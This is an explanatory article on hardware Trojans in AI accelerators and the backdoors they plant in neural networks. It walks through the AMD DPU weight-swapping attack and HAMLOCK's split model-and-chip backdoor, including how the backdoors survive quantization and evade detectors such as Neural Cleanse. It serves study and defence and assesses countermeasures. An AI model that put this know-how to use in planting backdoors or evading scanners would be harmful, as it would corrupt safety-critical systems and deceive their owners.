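# Hardware Trojans in AI Accelerators and the Attestation of FPGA Bitstreams

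## How AI accelerators are built and where a Trojan can enter

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to an electronic circuit. Someone with access to a chip's design or manufacture adds a small amount of logic that does nothing until a particular condition occurs, then alters the chip's behaviour. Researchers first studied the problem in general-purpose processors and in chips that encrypt data. Accelerators, which are chips or circuits loaded onto chips to run neural networks quickly, have since become another target. A Trojan in an accelerator can make a network misread a stop sign even when the network's file is unchanged from the developer's release.

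### Running a neural network on dedicated hardware

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers. In each layer, every artificial neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, which are set during training, then adds up the products and usually applies a simple function such as replacing negative results with zero. The results, called activations, feed the next layer. The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. Running a trained network on new inputs is called inference.

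Most of the work is therefore one operation, multiply and accumulate, which an accelerator performs in parallel on an array of units. Designers also save hardware through quantization, which stores the network's numbers in fewer bits. *SIRA* (Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard method, which is to divide each number by a scale factor, round to the nearest integer, and clip to the range that the format allows. The scale factor for *b* bits is often the largest magnitude among the numbers, divided by 2^(*b*−1) − 1. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5 and the format has 8 bits, the scale factor is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.3 becomes the integer 76.

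This coarseness reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Umuroglu and colleagues trained a small image classifier that scored 70.52% with ordinary 32-bit numbers and between 69.78% and 70.55% with 4-bit ones, depending on the scale factors. But a deliberate change to a single bit can greatly alter a weight. Flipping the top bit of the 8-bit integer 76 turns it into −52, so a weight of 0.3 becomes roughly −0.2.

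Accelerators for FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips described below, follow one of two layouts or a mixture of them. In a layer-by-layer design, a single general array computes one layer at a time, storing the results in a buffer and loading new weights before the next layer. The same circuit can run many networks, as *A Parameterizable Convolution Accelerator for Embedded Deep Learning Applications* (2026) points out, but it needs buffering, and part of the array stands idle on small layers. In a dataflow design, each layer has its own block of hardware, sized to fit, and data stream through the blocks in sequence. Umuroglu and colleagues credit this arrangement with very low delay and high throughput, but engineers have to redesign the accelerator for every new network, and the chip's resources limit the size of the network. According to *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications*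 (2025), designs range from circuits that accept several models to circuits with one model's weights fixed inside them.

An attacker who tampers with a dataflow accelerator can learn the structure of the victim's network from the circuit, and sometimes the weights, while one who tampers with a layer-by-layer accelerator usually knows neither. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) stress this point in *Evil from Within*, explaining that when a company builds a general accelerator, the model it will run has often not yet been trained, and the model's developer is often a different company.

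### From source code to a working chip

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip whose circuit is fixed at the factory. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is manufactured as a grid of configurable parts, and its owner sets the circuit later by loading a configuration file called the bitstream. Most FPGA logic consists of lookup tables (LUTs), which are small truth tables. A four-input LUT holds sixteen bits, one output for each combination of inputs, so the bitstream can set those bits to produce any logic function of four signals. Other bits in the file connect the LUTs to one another. FPGAs suit neural networks because algorithms and number formats change faster than new chips can be manufactured. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes FPGAs near sensors, where delay matters, and FPGAs in data centres that provide a shared inference service.

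Both routes begin with source code, and the design passes through many suppliers and tools before it becomes hardware. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) follows this path stage by stage. Engineers usually license some finished blocks from other firms, and the accelerator may itself be one of these blocks, so a dishonest supplier can deliver a block that already contains a Trojan. A program may then translate a software-like description into a hardware description, which a synthesis tool turns into a netlist, the list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. A compromised tool can insert logic at either step. Other software checks that the netlist still matches the source, but an attacker who also controls the checker can make it accept the added logic. Later tools add test circuitry, place the gates and route the wires, and tampering there could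 leave a hidden access port.

Hashmat and colleagues ask what an attacker could do by corrupting only this software, without touching the design files or the factory. They identify 717 possible attacks, rate 60 of them as highly feasible, and carried out three on open-source design tools. Their classification scheme generates the 717 as combinations, so the figure measures the breadth of the exposure, not how often attacks occur. Such attacks are a concern because more than 90% of codebases in the computer hardware and semiconductor sector include open-source components, and a chip designer who trusts a tool also trusts every component inside it.

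After synthesis, the ASIC and FPGA routes diverge. For an ASIC, each gate in the netlist refers to an entry in a standard-cell library, a catalogue of ready-made gates with their physical layouts. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, consider a corrupt supplier of that catalogue. The usual practice of assessing Trojans in source code or netlists does not capture this attack, because the malicious behaviour is inside a cell. The finished layout goes to a foundry, usually another company, since most design firms don't own a state-of-the-art factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) names three parties who could change the layout at this point: the foundry, a rogue process engineer, and someone who intercepts the files in transit.

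The last software step in building an FPGA accelerator writes a bitstream file. Whoever controls that step can add logic to the file, and whoever can load files onto the device can replace the bitstream entirely. Customers have trouble checking for tampering because FPGA vendors do not publish the bitstream format. The blank chip also goes through a foundry and the rest of the same manufacturing chain as any ASIC, so its owner has to trust both the silicon and the bitstream.

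Warnecke and colleagues observe that a single rogue party is often enough to insert a Trojan. Each participant sees only its own part of the work, and licensed blocks often come in a form the buyer cannot inspect.

### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan normally has two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, and the payload is what it does once active. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on accelerators and defences against them, lists payloads that change weights, corrupt the arithmetic, disturb the clock, rewire the links between processing units, leak data or drain a battery. Payloads that change a network's output matter most here.

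Triggers differ in where the activating condition comes from. An input-based trigger fires on particular data: a chosen image, a rare value inside the network, or a sequence of such values. Lee and colleagues also describe variants that fire on an unusual pattern of control signals, such as repeated access to one memory address. A counter-based trigger fires after a set number of clock cycles or operations, regardless of the data. An externally programmed trigger is inactive when the chip ships, and the attacker supplies the condition or the payload once the device is in use. Warnecke and colleagues chose this last type for their Trojan in a commercial AMD accelerator because the attacker then does not need to know the victim's model when the chip is made. A few published Trojans have no trigger and are always on, but Lee and colleagues call this rare because ordinary tests are likely to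 expose a permanent fault.

Ordinary tests seldom expose a Trojan that waits for a trigger, because a long trigger pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance. If a trigger compares *k* wires carrying random data with a fixed pattern on every clock cycle, the chance of a match on any one cycle is 1 in 2^*k*, and the average wait is 2^*k* cycles. With 24 wires, that is 16.8 million cycles, or about 0.17 seconds at 100 MHz (100 million cycles a second), so any test would set off the trigger almost at once. With 64 wires, the average wait is 1.8 × 10^19 cycles, or about 5,800 years, and an hour of random testing has roughly one chance in 51 million of setting it off. Testing a thousand chips in parallel reduces the average wait to 5.8 years, which is still far too long for factory testing.

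Real data are not random. Activations in a neural network cluster heavily around certain values, including zero, so some patterns occur far more often than the formula predicts and others almost never occur. The formula still captures the attacker's advantage over the tester. The attacker knows the pattern and can produce it on the first attempt, while the tester knows neither the pattern nor which of the chip's many wires to check. A longer accuracy test of, say, ten thousand labelled images helps little, because a competent attacker will have chosen a pattern that such images are unlikely to produce.

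### Three other ways to corrupt a network's answers

A model backdoor has a similar effect to a hardware Trojan, but it is hidden in the model's weights, and a chosen pattern in the input triggers it. The backdoor is part of the model file and works on any chip that hasn't been tampered with. The owner can therefore look for it by examining the file or by comparing its hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint, with that of a clean copy. Neither method detects a hardware Trojan. In the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, the model outside the accelerator never changes, so it passes every cryptographic check. An attack can also combine the two, as *HAMLOCK* (2025) does by splitting a single backdoor between the weights and the chip.

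A fault attack disturbs a circuit while it runs, without changing its design. The best-known example is Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some rows of memory cells causes electrical interference that flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) brought the technique to the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics processor, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that it cut one model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. Researchers who design hardware Trojans often contrast them with fault attacks, which they call unreliable. Warnecke and colleagues cite a finding that a single flip could take days, but Lee and colleagues cite an attack that flipped about 20 bits in under 100 seconds. *GPUThor* (2026) further weakens the claim of unreliability by reporting up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics processors. These flips occurred in memory with error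 correction, the defence that Nvidia had recommended.

Rowhammer and hardware Trojans are better distinguished by when the attacker needs access. Rowhammer requires someone to run code on the victim's machine during the attack, whereas a Trojan is already in place and the attacker may only need to show a camera an image that triggers it. The two therefore call for different defences. *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* (Rahaman, Paria et al.) also treats fault injection and Trojan insertion as separate classes.

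Tampering through firmware or memory also leaves the circuit unchanged. The attacker takes over another component of the server and uses it to overwrite the model. Eclypsium, a security firm in Portland, Oregon, demonstrated this on an Nvidia platform in October 2026. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which greatly raised its estimate of the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the tampered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The researchers got in through either a small computer that administrators use to manage servers remotely or a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that handles networking and security for its host. AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit, also abbreviated DPU, is unrelated. Such a management computer or data processing unit can use direct memory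 access, which lets it read and write the machine's memory without going through the main processor. In a separate talk, Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, showed how to bypass the secure start-up of Nvidia's BlueField 3 data processing unit and then attack the host's memory from it.

The October attack took less than a minute, but the intruder needed a network position with access to one of those components, and certain security settings had to be off. Nvidia replied that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack path. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security researcher who reviewed the work for CNN, also considered it an ordinary direct memory access attack and had no reason to doubt the results.

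No one had altered a chip in this attack, which news coverage fairly described as a hack of AI hardware. The altered weights were in memory, where a check could in principle find them. Lee and colleagues describe one such check. The accelerator stores a cryptographic hash with each block of data in external memory and recomputes the hash when it reads the block. If a bit has changed, the two hashes don't match. This check would miss a Trojan that swaps weights inside the accelerator after the comparison.

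### The first proposal, and the record of real cases

Clements and Lao (2018) introduced the idea in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, and Warnecke and colleagues credit it jointly to them and a separate group led by Li. In Clements and Lao's scenario, a company sends a trained network to a factory to be made into a chip, perhaps with the weights wired in for speed. A dishonest party in the supply chain can read the whole network from the design files, but not the data used to train or test it. The attacker picks one input as the trigger, finds the few neurons whose outputs must change to alter the final answer, and adds circuits that change those outputs only when the network's internal values match those the trigger produces.

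They tested this on two seven-layer classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. For a digit image chosen to look legitimate, causing any wrong answer required changing 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two of 5,880. Forcing one particular wrong answer required changing 0.39%, or about 23. (The paper's abstract instead gives 0.03% for forcing a particular wrong answer.) On the ordinary test images, the altered networks gave the same predictions as the originals in every setting.

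The experiment ran entirely in software, so it measured how few neurons an attacker would have to disturb, but not the size or power consumption of the added circuit. It also did not test the prediction that existing detection methods would miss the circuit. The Trojan required the network to be final before manufacture, and it responded to one prepared input, whereas a model backdoor responds to any image that carries the right mark. Later work used real accelerator designs and set out to remove these limits.

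Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), who devised *HAMLOCK*, argue that the threat is practical "despite the lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving deep learning accelerators. They name no confirmed case of a Trojan in a deployed accelerator. They don't claim that none exists, and they could hardly do so, since a dormant Trojan produces no incident to observe. The absence of reports is some evidence that such attacks are rare or difficult, but poor evidence that any particular chip is free of Trojans.

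Amgain and colleagues say that documented silicon backdoors exist in military-grade FPGAs, but the famous case is much more ambiguous than that phrase suggests. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012), Skorobogatov and Woods, of the University of Cambridge and the firm Quo Vadis Labs, examined the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Microsemi. They scanned the commands that the chip's test port accepts and found undocumented functions. They then extracted the secret key to those functions from tiny variations in the chip's electrical emissions. They reported that an attacker with the key could disable the chip's security, read its unencrypted configuration or destroy the chip. The functions were in the silicon rather than in a loaded file, so no update could remove them.

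A draft leaked that May, and the press reported that China had planted backdoors in American military chips. Schneier (2012), a security writer, relayed the news under the title *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*. In SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip Used by U.S. Military*, Microsemi said that it could neither confirm nor deny the claims because the researchers had not supplied the necessary technical details. It maintained that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", that access required the customer's own passcode, and that it checked shipped devices to make sure the function was disabled. Robert Graham of Errata Security accepted that the researchers had found a backdoor but saw no evidence that it was malicious or that anyone in China had put it there.

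The researchers had not accused China. On his page *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov rejects that reading of the drafts and says that Microsemi, after reviewing the findings with them, confirmed that the function was the factory's test interface. If his account is right, the ProASIC3 contained an undocumented and dangerous way in that its own maker had designed for testing, not a Trojan inserted by a supplier or a foundry. A buyer could not have found the interface by comparing one ProASIC3 with another, because it was part of the genuine design.

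## A programmable Trojan in a commercial accelerator: the AMD DPU

An attacker who tampers with a general-purpose accelerator during design or manufacture usually has no specific network to target. Warnecke and colleagues worked around this with a weight-swapping circuit that the attacker builds into the accelerator empty and fills once the device is in use. They released a preprint in 2023 and a revised version for the ACSAC security conference in 2024. The preprint describes the attack's limits more openly.

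Warnecke and colleagues attacked the DPU, a commercial accelerator design that customers load onto an FPGA. Xilinx developed it before AMD bought the company. The DPU works layer by layer. An ordinary processor beside it sends instructions, weights and data a piece at a time, and the DPU has no record of which network they belong to. Its on-chip memory cannot hold a whole network, so a Trojan can carry only a handful of replacement weights rather than a complete malicious copy. In *Vitis AI 6.1*, AMD replaced the DPU on its newer chips. It now calls the DPU deprecated, but Xilinx release notes list an update to the attacked version for the 2025 tools.

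### From an empty circuit to a wrong answer

The attack has four stages. In the first, insertion, a dishonest designer or supplier adds circuitry that can store replacement weights, identify where they belong and swap them in. The storage is still empty, so the accelerator computes correctly and even a perfect test of its behaviour would find nothing wrong.

The second stage, backdoor compression, starts once the victim is using the device. The attacker obtains the victim's trained network, makes a copy that contains a model backdoor, and lists the weights that differ between the two. "Compression" means keeping this list short. In the loading stage, the attacker converts the listed weights to the accelerator's number format and writes them into the Trojan.

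The attacker does not need to act again during execution. When the victim runs the original network, its weights are loaded from external memory into a buffer on the chip. The Trojan checks their source addresses against its list. When an address matches, the Trojan writes its own stored value to the buffer instead of the incoming one, and all later arithmetic uses the replacement. The altered weights exist only inside the accelerator, so hashes of the network's file and of the copy in external memory remain correct.

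The hardware Trojan therefore triggers when weights arrive from certain addresses, which happens every time the target network runs. The payload installs a model backdoor that changes the answer only when the image contains a particular patch. In the experiment, a stop sign with the patch was classified as a "right of way" sign. Warnecke and colleagues write that the Trojan stays dormant for every other network, but the prototype they describe checks only addresses. It would also overwrite some of the weights of a different network stored at the same addresses, and that network would probably just make more mistakes.

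### A backdoor with few changed weights

Let θ be the original weights, δ the change to them, and f the network. F is a set of stop-sign images and T is the patch. The attacker wants to

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to f(x; θ + δ) = "stop" and f(x + T; θ + δ) = "right of way", for every x in F,

where ‖δ‖₀ is the number of weights that change. The first constraint keeps ordinary stop signs correct, and the second makes the patch work.

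Changing a few weights can be enough to flip a model's answer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) analyses the simplest case, a single input and a single layer, where the answer flips once the weight change closes the gap between the top two logits. Suppose "stop" leads "right of way" by 6, and the patch drives one neuron in the previous layer to an activation of 20. Raising the weight from that neuron to the "right of way" output by slightly more than 0.3 adds slightly more than 6 to the logit and flips the answer. If the same neuron has an activation of only 1 on an unmarked stop sign, the logit rises by about 0.3 and the answer stays the same. Warnecke and colleagues therefore design the patch to excite one neuron strongly, and they let only the final layer change.

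Standard training methods cannot directly minimise the number of changed weights, because a count jumps from one whole number to the next. The researchers therefore minimise the errors on plain and patched images plus a penalty, λ‖δ‖ₚ, where δ is the set of weight changes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With p = 0, the penalty is a smoothed version of the count, and the size of each change does not matter. With p = 1, it is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and with p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares, which penalises large single changes most. The researchers then keep only the largest changes, as many as it takes for the model to misclassify 90% of patched images. They needed none of the victim's training data, only 30 photographs of stop signs that they took in their own city.

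### Why the smallest backdoor fails after quantization

The p = 0 penalty, called L0 regularization, gave by far the shortest lists. But the DPU runs on 8-bit integers, and after quantization those lists were useless. The table shows how many weights differ from the original in a VGG-16-type network, a common image classifier. Quantization changed the count only in the L0 column.

| Share of image under the patch | Earlier method without a penalty | L0, before → after quantization | L1 | L2 |
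|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 1,339 | 139 → 43,739 | 617 | 813 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 → 43,739 | 80 | 202 |
| 4.00% | 87 | 3 → 43,739 | 63 | 74 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 → 43,739 | 7 | 12 |

The cause is that the weights in a layer share a multiplier, called the scale. In AMD's version, the scale is a power of two and the integers it multiplies range from −128 to 127, according to *Vitis*, a documentation page for the quantization toolkit MQBench. AMD's *vitis_quantize.VitisQuantizer* (2022) states that power-of-two scaling is the default and that the DPU cannot run networks that use the floating-point alternative.

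Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.45. A multiplier of 256 turns it into 115 and turns a weight of 0.3 into 77. If the backdoor raises a single weight to 0.9, that weight would become 230, which is outside the range, so the quantizer has to lower the multiplier to 128. The weight of 0.3 then becomes 38, although the attacker never changed it, and nearly every other integer in the layer changes too. The Trojan would have to store almost the whole layer to reproduce this backdoor.

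L1 regularization penalizes large changes, so the altered weights stay within the existing range and the multiplier does not change. Seven changes before quantization therefore remain seven afterwards. Power-of-two scales probably also explain why the table has no intermediate cases, since the multiplier either stays the same or falls by at least half.

Seven changes is close to a best case. With a patch covering 2.25% of the image, L1 needed between 499 and 654 changes in three other networks with wider final layers. A face-recognition network with more than 10 million weights in its final layer needed only five changes, with a patch covering 7% of the image. The size of a minimal backdoor evidently depends more on the network and patch than on the number of weights available.

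### What happened on the device

In their preprint, Warnecke and colleagues ran the traffic-sign network on a development board with a Xilinx chip, using the patch that covers 6.25% of the image. The original network scored 97.43% on the test images in floating point and 94.49% after quantization. Replacing 30 weights to add the backdoor reduced accuracy to 94.42%, a loss of 0.07 percentage points, compared with almost three points from quantization.

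Quantization weakened the backdoor but did not affect the number of changes. In software, seven replacements had fooled the network on 90% of patched images, but they fooled it less often on the chip. Thirty replacements brought the success rate to 78.15%, and it levelled off near 83% after about 40. According to the abstract, the backdoor works "reliably", but with 30 replacements the network still classified more than one in five patched stop signs correctly. The preprint notes that a car classifies a stream of images as it approaches a sign, which gives the attack several chances. However, successive frames look similar, so an attack that fails on one is more likely to fail on the next.

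The Trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24%. The unmodified DPU used 37,379 LUTs and 90,309 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells), so if the percentage covers both, the Trojan added roughly 300 elements. It added no clock cycles, so timing the accelerator would not reveal it.

The abstract also says that the 30 weights are 0.069% of the network's parameters. That percentage implies a total of about 43,500, far too few for a VGG-16 network, whose convolutional layers alone normally have about 14.7 million weights. The total is close to the 44,032 weights in the final layer, which connects 1,024 neurons to 43 classes of sign. The exact denominator seems to be the 43,739 weights that changed under L0. The 30 weights are at most 0.0002% of the whole network, so the published percentage overstates the size of the change.

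Later attacks needed even fewer changes. Li, Luo and Zeng (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, inserted backdoors into quantized networks by flipping one bit, with an average success rate of 98.9% and almost no loss of accuracy. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, did the same for full-precision networks. Both papers study fault attacks on memory rather than hardware Trojans, and neither used the DPU. But if one bit is often enough, a weight-swapping Trojan needs little storage, and a defender cannot assume that the added circuit will be large.

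### Is detection "hardly possible"?

That verdict, from the paper's abstract, is close to right for anyone trying to find the Trojan by inspecting the circuit. The usual method compares a suspect circuit with a golden reference, a design known to be clean. If the designer or a supplier inserted the Trojan, no such reference exists. The same dishonest party would also control formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit meets its specification. The remaining options are to recover the circuit from the bitstream or photograph the chip under an electron microscope, and the analyst would still have to pick out a few hundred malicious elements in an unfamiliar design.

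Warnecke and colleagues concede that comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same quantized network run in software would expose discrepancies. They object that the backdoor and its patch would remain unknown. Those details matter to an investigator, but a buyer deciding whether to trust the chip only needs to know that it computes incorrectly.

The comparison is also more powerful than the paper suggests, because it does not depend on finding the patch. The Trojan swaps the weights on every run, whatever the image. Accuracy on unpatched images fell from 94.49% to 94.42%, which in a test set of about 6,300 means that at least four images received a different answer. Comparing every logit instead of just the winning class should reveal the difference much sooner, since a replaced weight shifts a logit whenever the neuron feeding it is active and the shift is large enough to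 survive rounding.

AMD recommended this kind of comparison for ordinary debugging. AMD's *Caffe Workflow* (2021) instructs developers to run one input through both a software reference and the DPU, then check that the output files are identical. If the last layer's output differs, they work forward from the first layer until they find the fault. AMD's *Troubleshooting Support* describes a newer tool that runs saved inputs on the board and reports any mismatch with the simulated outputs. The same check would catch the published Trojan if the reference came from a machine the attacker did not control.

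A looser check would miss the backdoor. AMD's *Model Accuracy Validation Methodology*, written for the DPU's successor, accepts a chip if its accuracy is within one percentage point of the quantized network's accuracy on an ordinary processor. The backdoored DPU would pass with a difference of 0.07 percentage points.

A tester can reasonably demand identical outputs only because integer addition gives the same total in any order. Floating-point addition rounds at each step, so the order can change the total. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) computed a quantity that should equal exactly 1 and got 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an Nvidia H100. They then altered networks so that a chosen image got different answers on different processors, though none of the processors contained a Trojan. On floating-point hardware, a tester therefore has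 to allow some tolerance, and a mismatch may come from the network rather than the chip.

Deciding when to test is a harder problem for the defender. Until the attacker loads the replacement weights, the DPU's outputs are correct and an acceptance test finds nothing. The attacker may also build the Trojan into every car but load the weights into only a few, as Warnecke and colleagues suggest, so testing a sample of cars would probably miss the affected ones. The owner would have to repeat the comparison on each device while it is in service. Running everything twice would defeat the purpose of an accelerator, and how to make the comparison with less computation is a separate question.

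### Shuffling the weights

The other countermeasure they concede is to permute the weights before sending them to the accelerator. The neurons in a hidden layer can stand in any order, as long as the connections into and out of them move together. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers, σ is the function that each neuron applies to its sum, and P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

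W₂ σ(W₁x) = (W₂P⁻¹) σ(PW₁x).

Reordering the neurons leaves the network's answers unchanged but puts different weights at the addresses on the Trojan's list. If 1,024 neurons are shuffled at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping its position. The expected number of the 30 replacement weights that still land where the attacker intended is about 0.03. Möller and colleagues use this kind of reordering for the opposite purpose, to change floating-point sums and help create a backdoor. Reordering does not change the sums on an integer accelerator.

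Permutation may be able to reveal the prototype Trojan, although Warnecke and colleagues say it can only stop the Trojan from working. The prototype matches addresses and replaces a whole 16-byte memory line at a time, so after a shuffle it would still trigger and could overwrite up to 480 weights with values meant for other neurons. That damage should be easier to notice in a comparison with software than 30 carefully chosen changes.

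The owner would need to reshuffle the weights from time to time, perhaps at each start-up. In the second stage of the attack, the attacker copies the network from the device, and the copy would include any permutation fixed at the factory. Warnecke and colleagues did not test this defence, and it works only against a Trojan that finds its targets by location.

### The attacker, and the step to fixed chips

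The attack requires one party to alter the accelerator's design and another, possibly the same one, to gain access to the device later, copy its network and load the weights. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gain this access remotely, during a routine inspection or by breaking in, and they consider the attack feasible for states and multinational corporations. Copying the network is plausible because they worked out enough of AMD's proprietary file format for compiled networks to extract the weights automatically.

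The need for later access weakens the case for using a Trojan. Someone who can read the network and write to the accelerator may well be able to change the network's file directly. The Trojan is worth the effort only against a victim who checks the file's hash. Military and aerospace systems, which Warnecke and colleagues name as likely targets, are among the most likely to check it, but they are probably also among the hardest to access a second time.

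In the preprint, Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge a further limit that they later left out: the Trojan attacks only one network. If the owner installs a new one, the attacker needs a copy of it and has to load new weights, which the researchers call cumbersome. Small updates may not remove the backdoor. When they trained three networks on new data for 20 more rounds, the backdoors still succeeded 79% to 92% of the time on average, depending on the network and the method. However, those tests were run in software, and the attack had already worked less well on the chip.

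They also argue that the result applies to ASICs as well as FPGAs, because ASIC accelerators such as Google's TPU have a similar architecture, so a designer could add the same swapping circuit. This argument is convincing for the swap itself, which requires only that weights pass through a known point on their way to a buffer.

It is less convincing for the programming, which was meant to solve the problem they started from. In the experiment, they loaded the weights by updating the FPGA's bitstream and did not build a way to load them into a finished chip. They acknowledge that an attacker who can update the bitstream can add the entire Trojan in the same update, without corrupting the design beforehand. The new bitstream would also have a new hash, which the owner could check. An ASIC has no bitstream, so the attacker would have to add rewritable storage and a hidden interface for writing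 to that storage. The preprint says only that one "can imagine" such an interface, and the 0.24% overhead does not include it. A defender can also search for undocumented interfaces, as Skorobogatov and Woods did when they scanned the commands of the ProASIC3's test port.

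## A backdoor split between model and chip: HAMLOCK

The Trojan in the AMD accelerator stored a complete model backdoor as replacement weights. HAMLOCK, which Amgain and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The network's weights detect the attacker's pattern, and the chip changes the answer. Neither part causes the chosen error without the other, so the model looks like an ordinary classifier when tested by itself.

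### Three neurons and two circuits

In the model, the attacker retunes one to three neurons to respond strongly to a small patch, a 3×3-pixel square in the experiments, and weakly to everything else. The simplest version uses one neuron in the first layer, which receives the pixels directly. A second version uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers. Its signal is less clean because earlier layers process the patch before it reaches the deeper neurons, but a defender who inspects the first layer may miss the backdoor. For this version, Amgain and colleagues chose neurons that could each be silenced with an accuracy loss of at most 0.05%, so their strong response has little effect on later layers.

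An ordinary backdoor would not give the chip such a convenient signal. The researchers examined a network backdoored through poisoned training data and found no single neuron that separated patched images from plain ones. A circuit would have had to watch many neurons, making it larger and easier to find.

The networks in the experiments use 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), which have one sign bit, eight exponent bits that give the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the number's magnitude, and 23 bits that locate the number between that power of two and the next. The trigger circuit reads only the sign or the exponent. The exponent is enough to distinguish an activation of 40, which lies between 32 and 64, from an activation of 3, which lies between 2 and 4. In the three-neuron version, all three activations must pass their thresholds. The payload circuit then raises the logit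 of the attacker's chosen class by a fixed amount, which the researchers set to 1.1 times the largest logit they had seen on a few ordinary images.

For example, a classifier with the classes "stop", "right of way" and "speed limit" might give a plain stop sign logits of 6, 2 and 1. The patch raises the tuned neuron from 0 to 8, but the weight from that neuron to "right of way" is only 0.05, so the "right of way" logit rises from 2 to 2.4. If the largest logit on ordinary images was 10, the payload adds 11.

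| Image | Chip | Tuned neuron | Logits: stop, right of way, speed limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop sign | Genuine or altered | 0 | 6, 2, 1 | Stop |
| Stop sign with patch | Genuine | 8 | 6, 2.4, 1 | Stop |
| Stop sign with patch | Altered | 8 | 6, 13.4, 1 | Right of way |

A conventional backdoor would need a weight above 0.5 instead of 0.05, so that the neuron could close the gap of 4 by itself. Most detectors look for that strong connection from patch to wrong answer, and HAMLOCK's model does not contain it.

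### Results on four sets of images

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The single-neuron version made the model assign every patched image to the chosen class in every test. The table gives the results for three neurons.

| Images | Network | Success with the Trojan | Accuracy on ordinary images, original → altered |
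|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 100% | 99.1% → 99.1% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 96.8% | 97.97% → 97.13% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 97.0% | 97.75% → 97.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.6% | 92.9% → 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 92.9% → 91.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 93.0% | 71.6% → 68.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 97.0% | 65.6% → 64.83% |

Without the Trojan, the model assigned at most 0.6% of patched images to the attacker's class. The attacker needed only 100 images for these results, and with five the attack on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10 still succeeded 70% of the time. Using more neurons makes the attack more reliable but the model less accurate. On the same network, using nine deep neurons instead of one raised the success rate from 74% to 97.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.3% to 89.3%.

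The largest loss of ordinary accuracy is 2.6 percentage points according to the paper's text, but its table includes a loss of 2.8 points for VGG-16 on ImageNet. Both figures are far above the 0.07 points lost in the attack on the AMD accelerator. Whether the owner notices depends on how the altered model reaches them, and Amgain and colleagues consider two routes.

A victim with few resources downloads a model that the attacker has already altered and sends it to a dishonest manufacturer, without ever seeing the original model's accuracy. Until the patch appears, the chip's outputs match those of the downloaded model running in software, so comparing the two on ordinary images does not expose the attack. This makes HAMLOCK harder to detect this way than the weight-swapping Trojan, which disturbs the arithmetic on every run.

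A victim with more resources trains a model and gives it to the manufacturer, who alters it before installing it. This victim is much better placed to notice the change, because they know how accurate the model was and can compare the chip with their own copy. In nine of the 21 combinations of images, network and attack version tested, accuracy fell by more than one percentage point, the tolerance AMD allows when validating the DPU's successor. A routine acceptance test with that limit would reject those chips even if no one suspected a Trojan.

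### Why detectors pass the model

Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that, for each class, the scanner searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign other images to that class. In the version that *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses, the search takes up to 300 steps per class and penalises large patches. The scanner then looks for a class whose patch is abnormally small. If the smallest patches for seven classes cover 9, 54, 57, 60, 63, 66 and 70 pixels, the median is 60 and the median distance from it is 6. The 9-pixel patch is 51 below the median, which is 8.5 times the median distance, so its class is suspect.

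A model altered by HAMLOCK still classifies a stop sign with the attacker's patch as "stop", so Neural Cleanse's search does not count the patch as a solution for any other class. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the altered models in five trials per setting.

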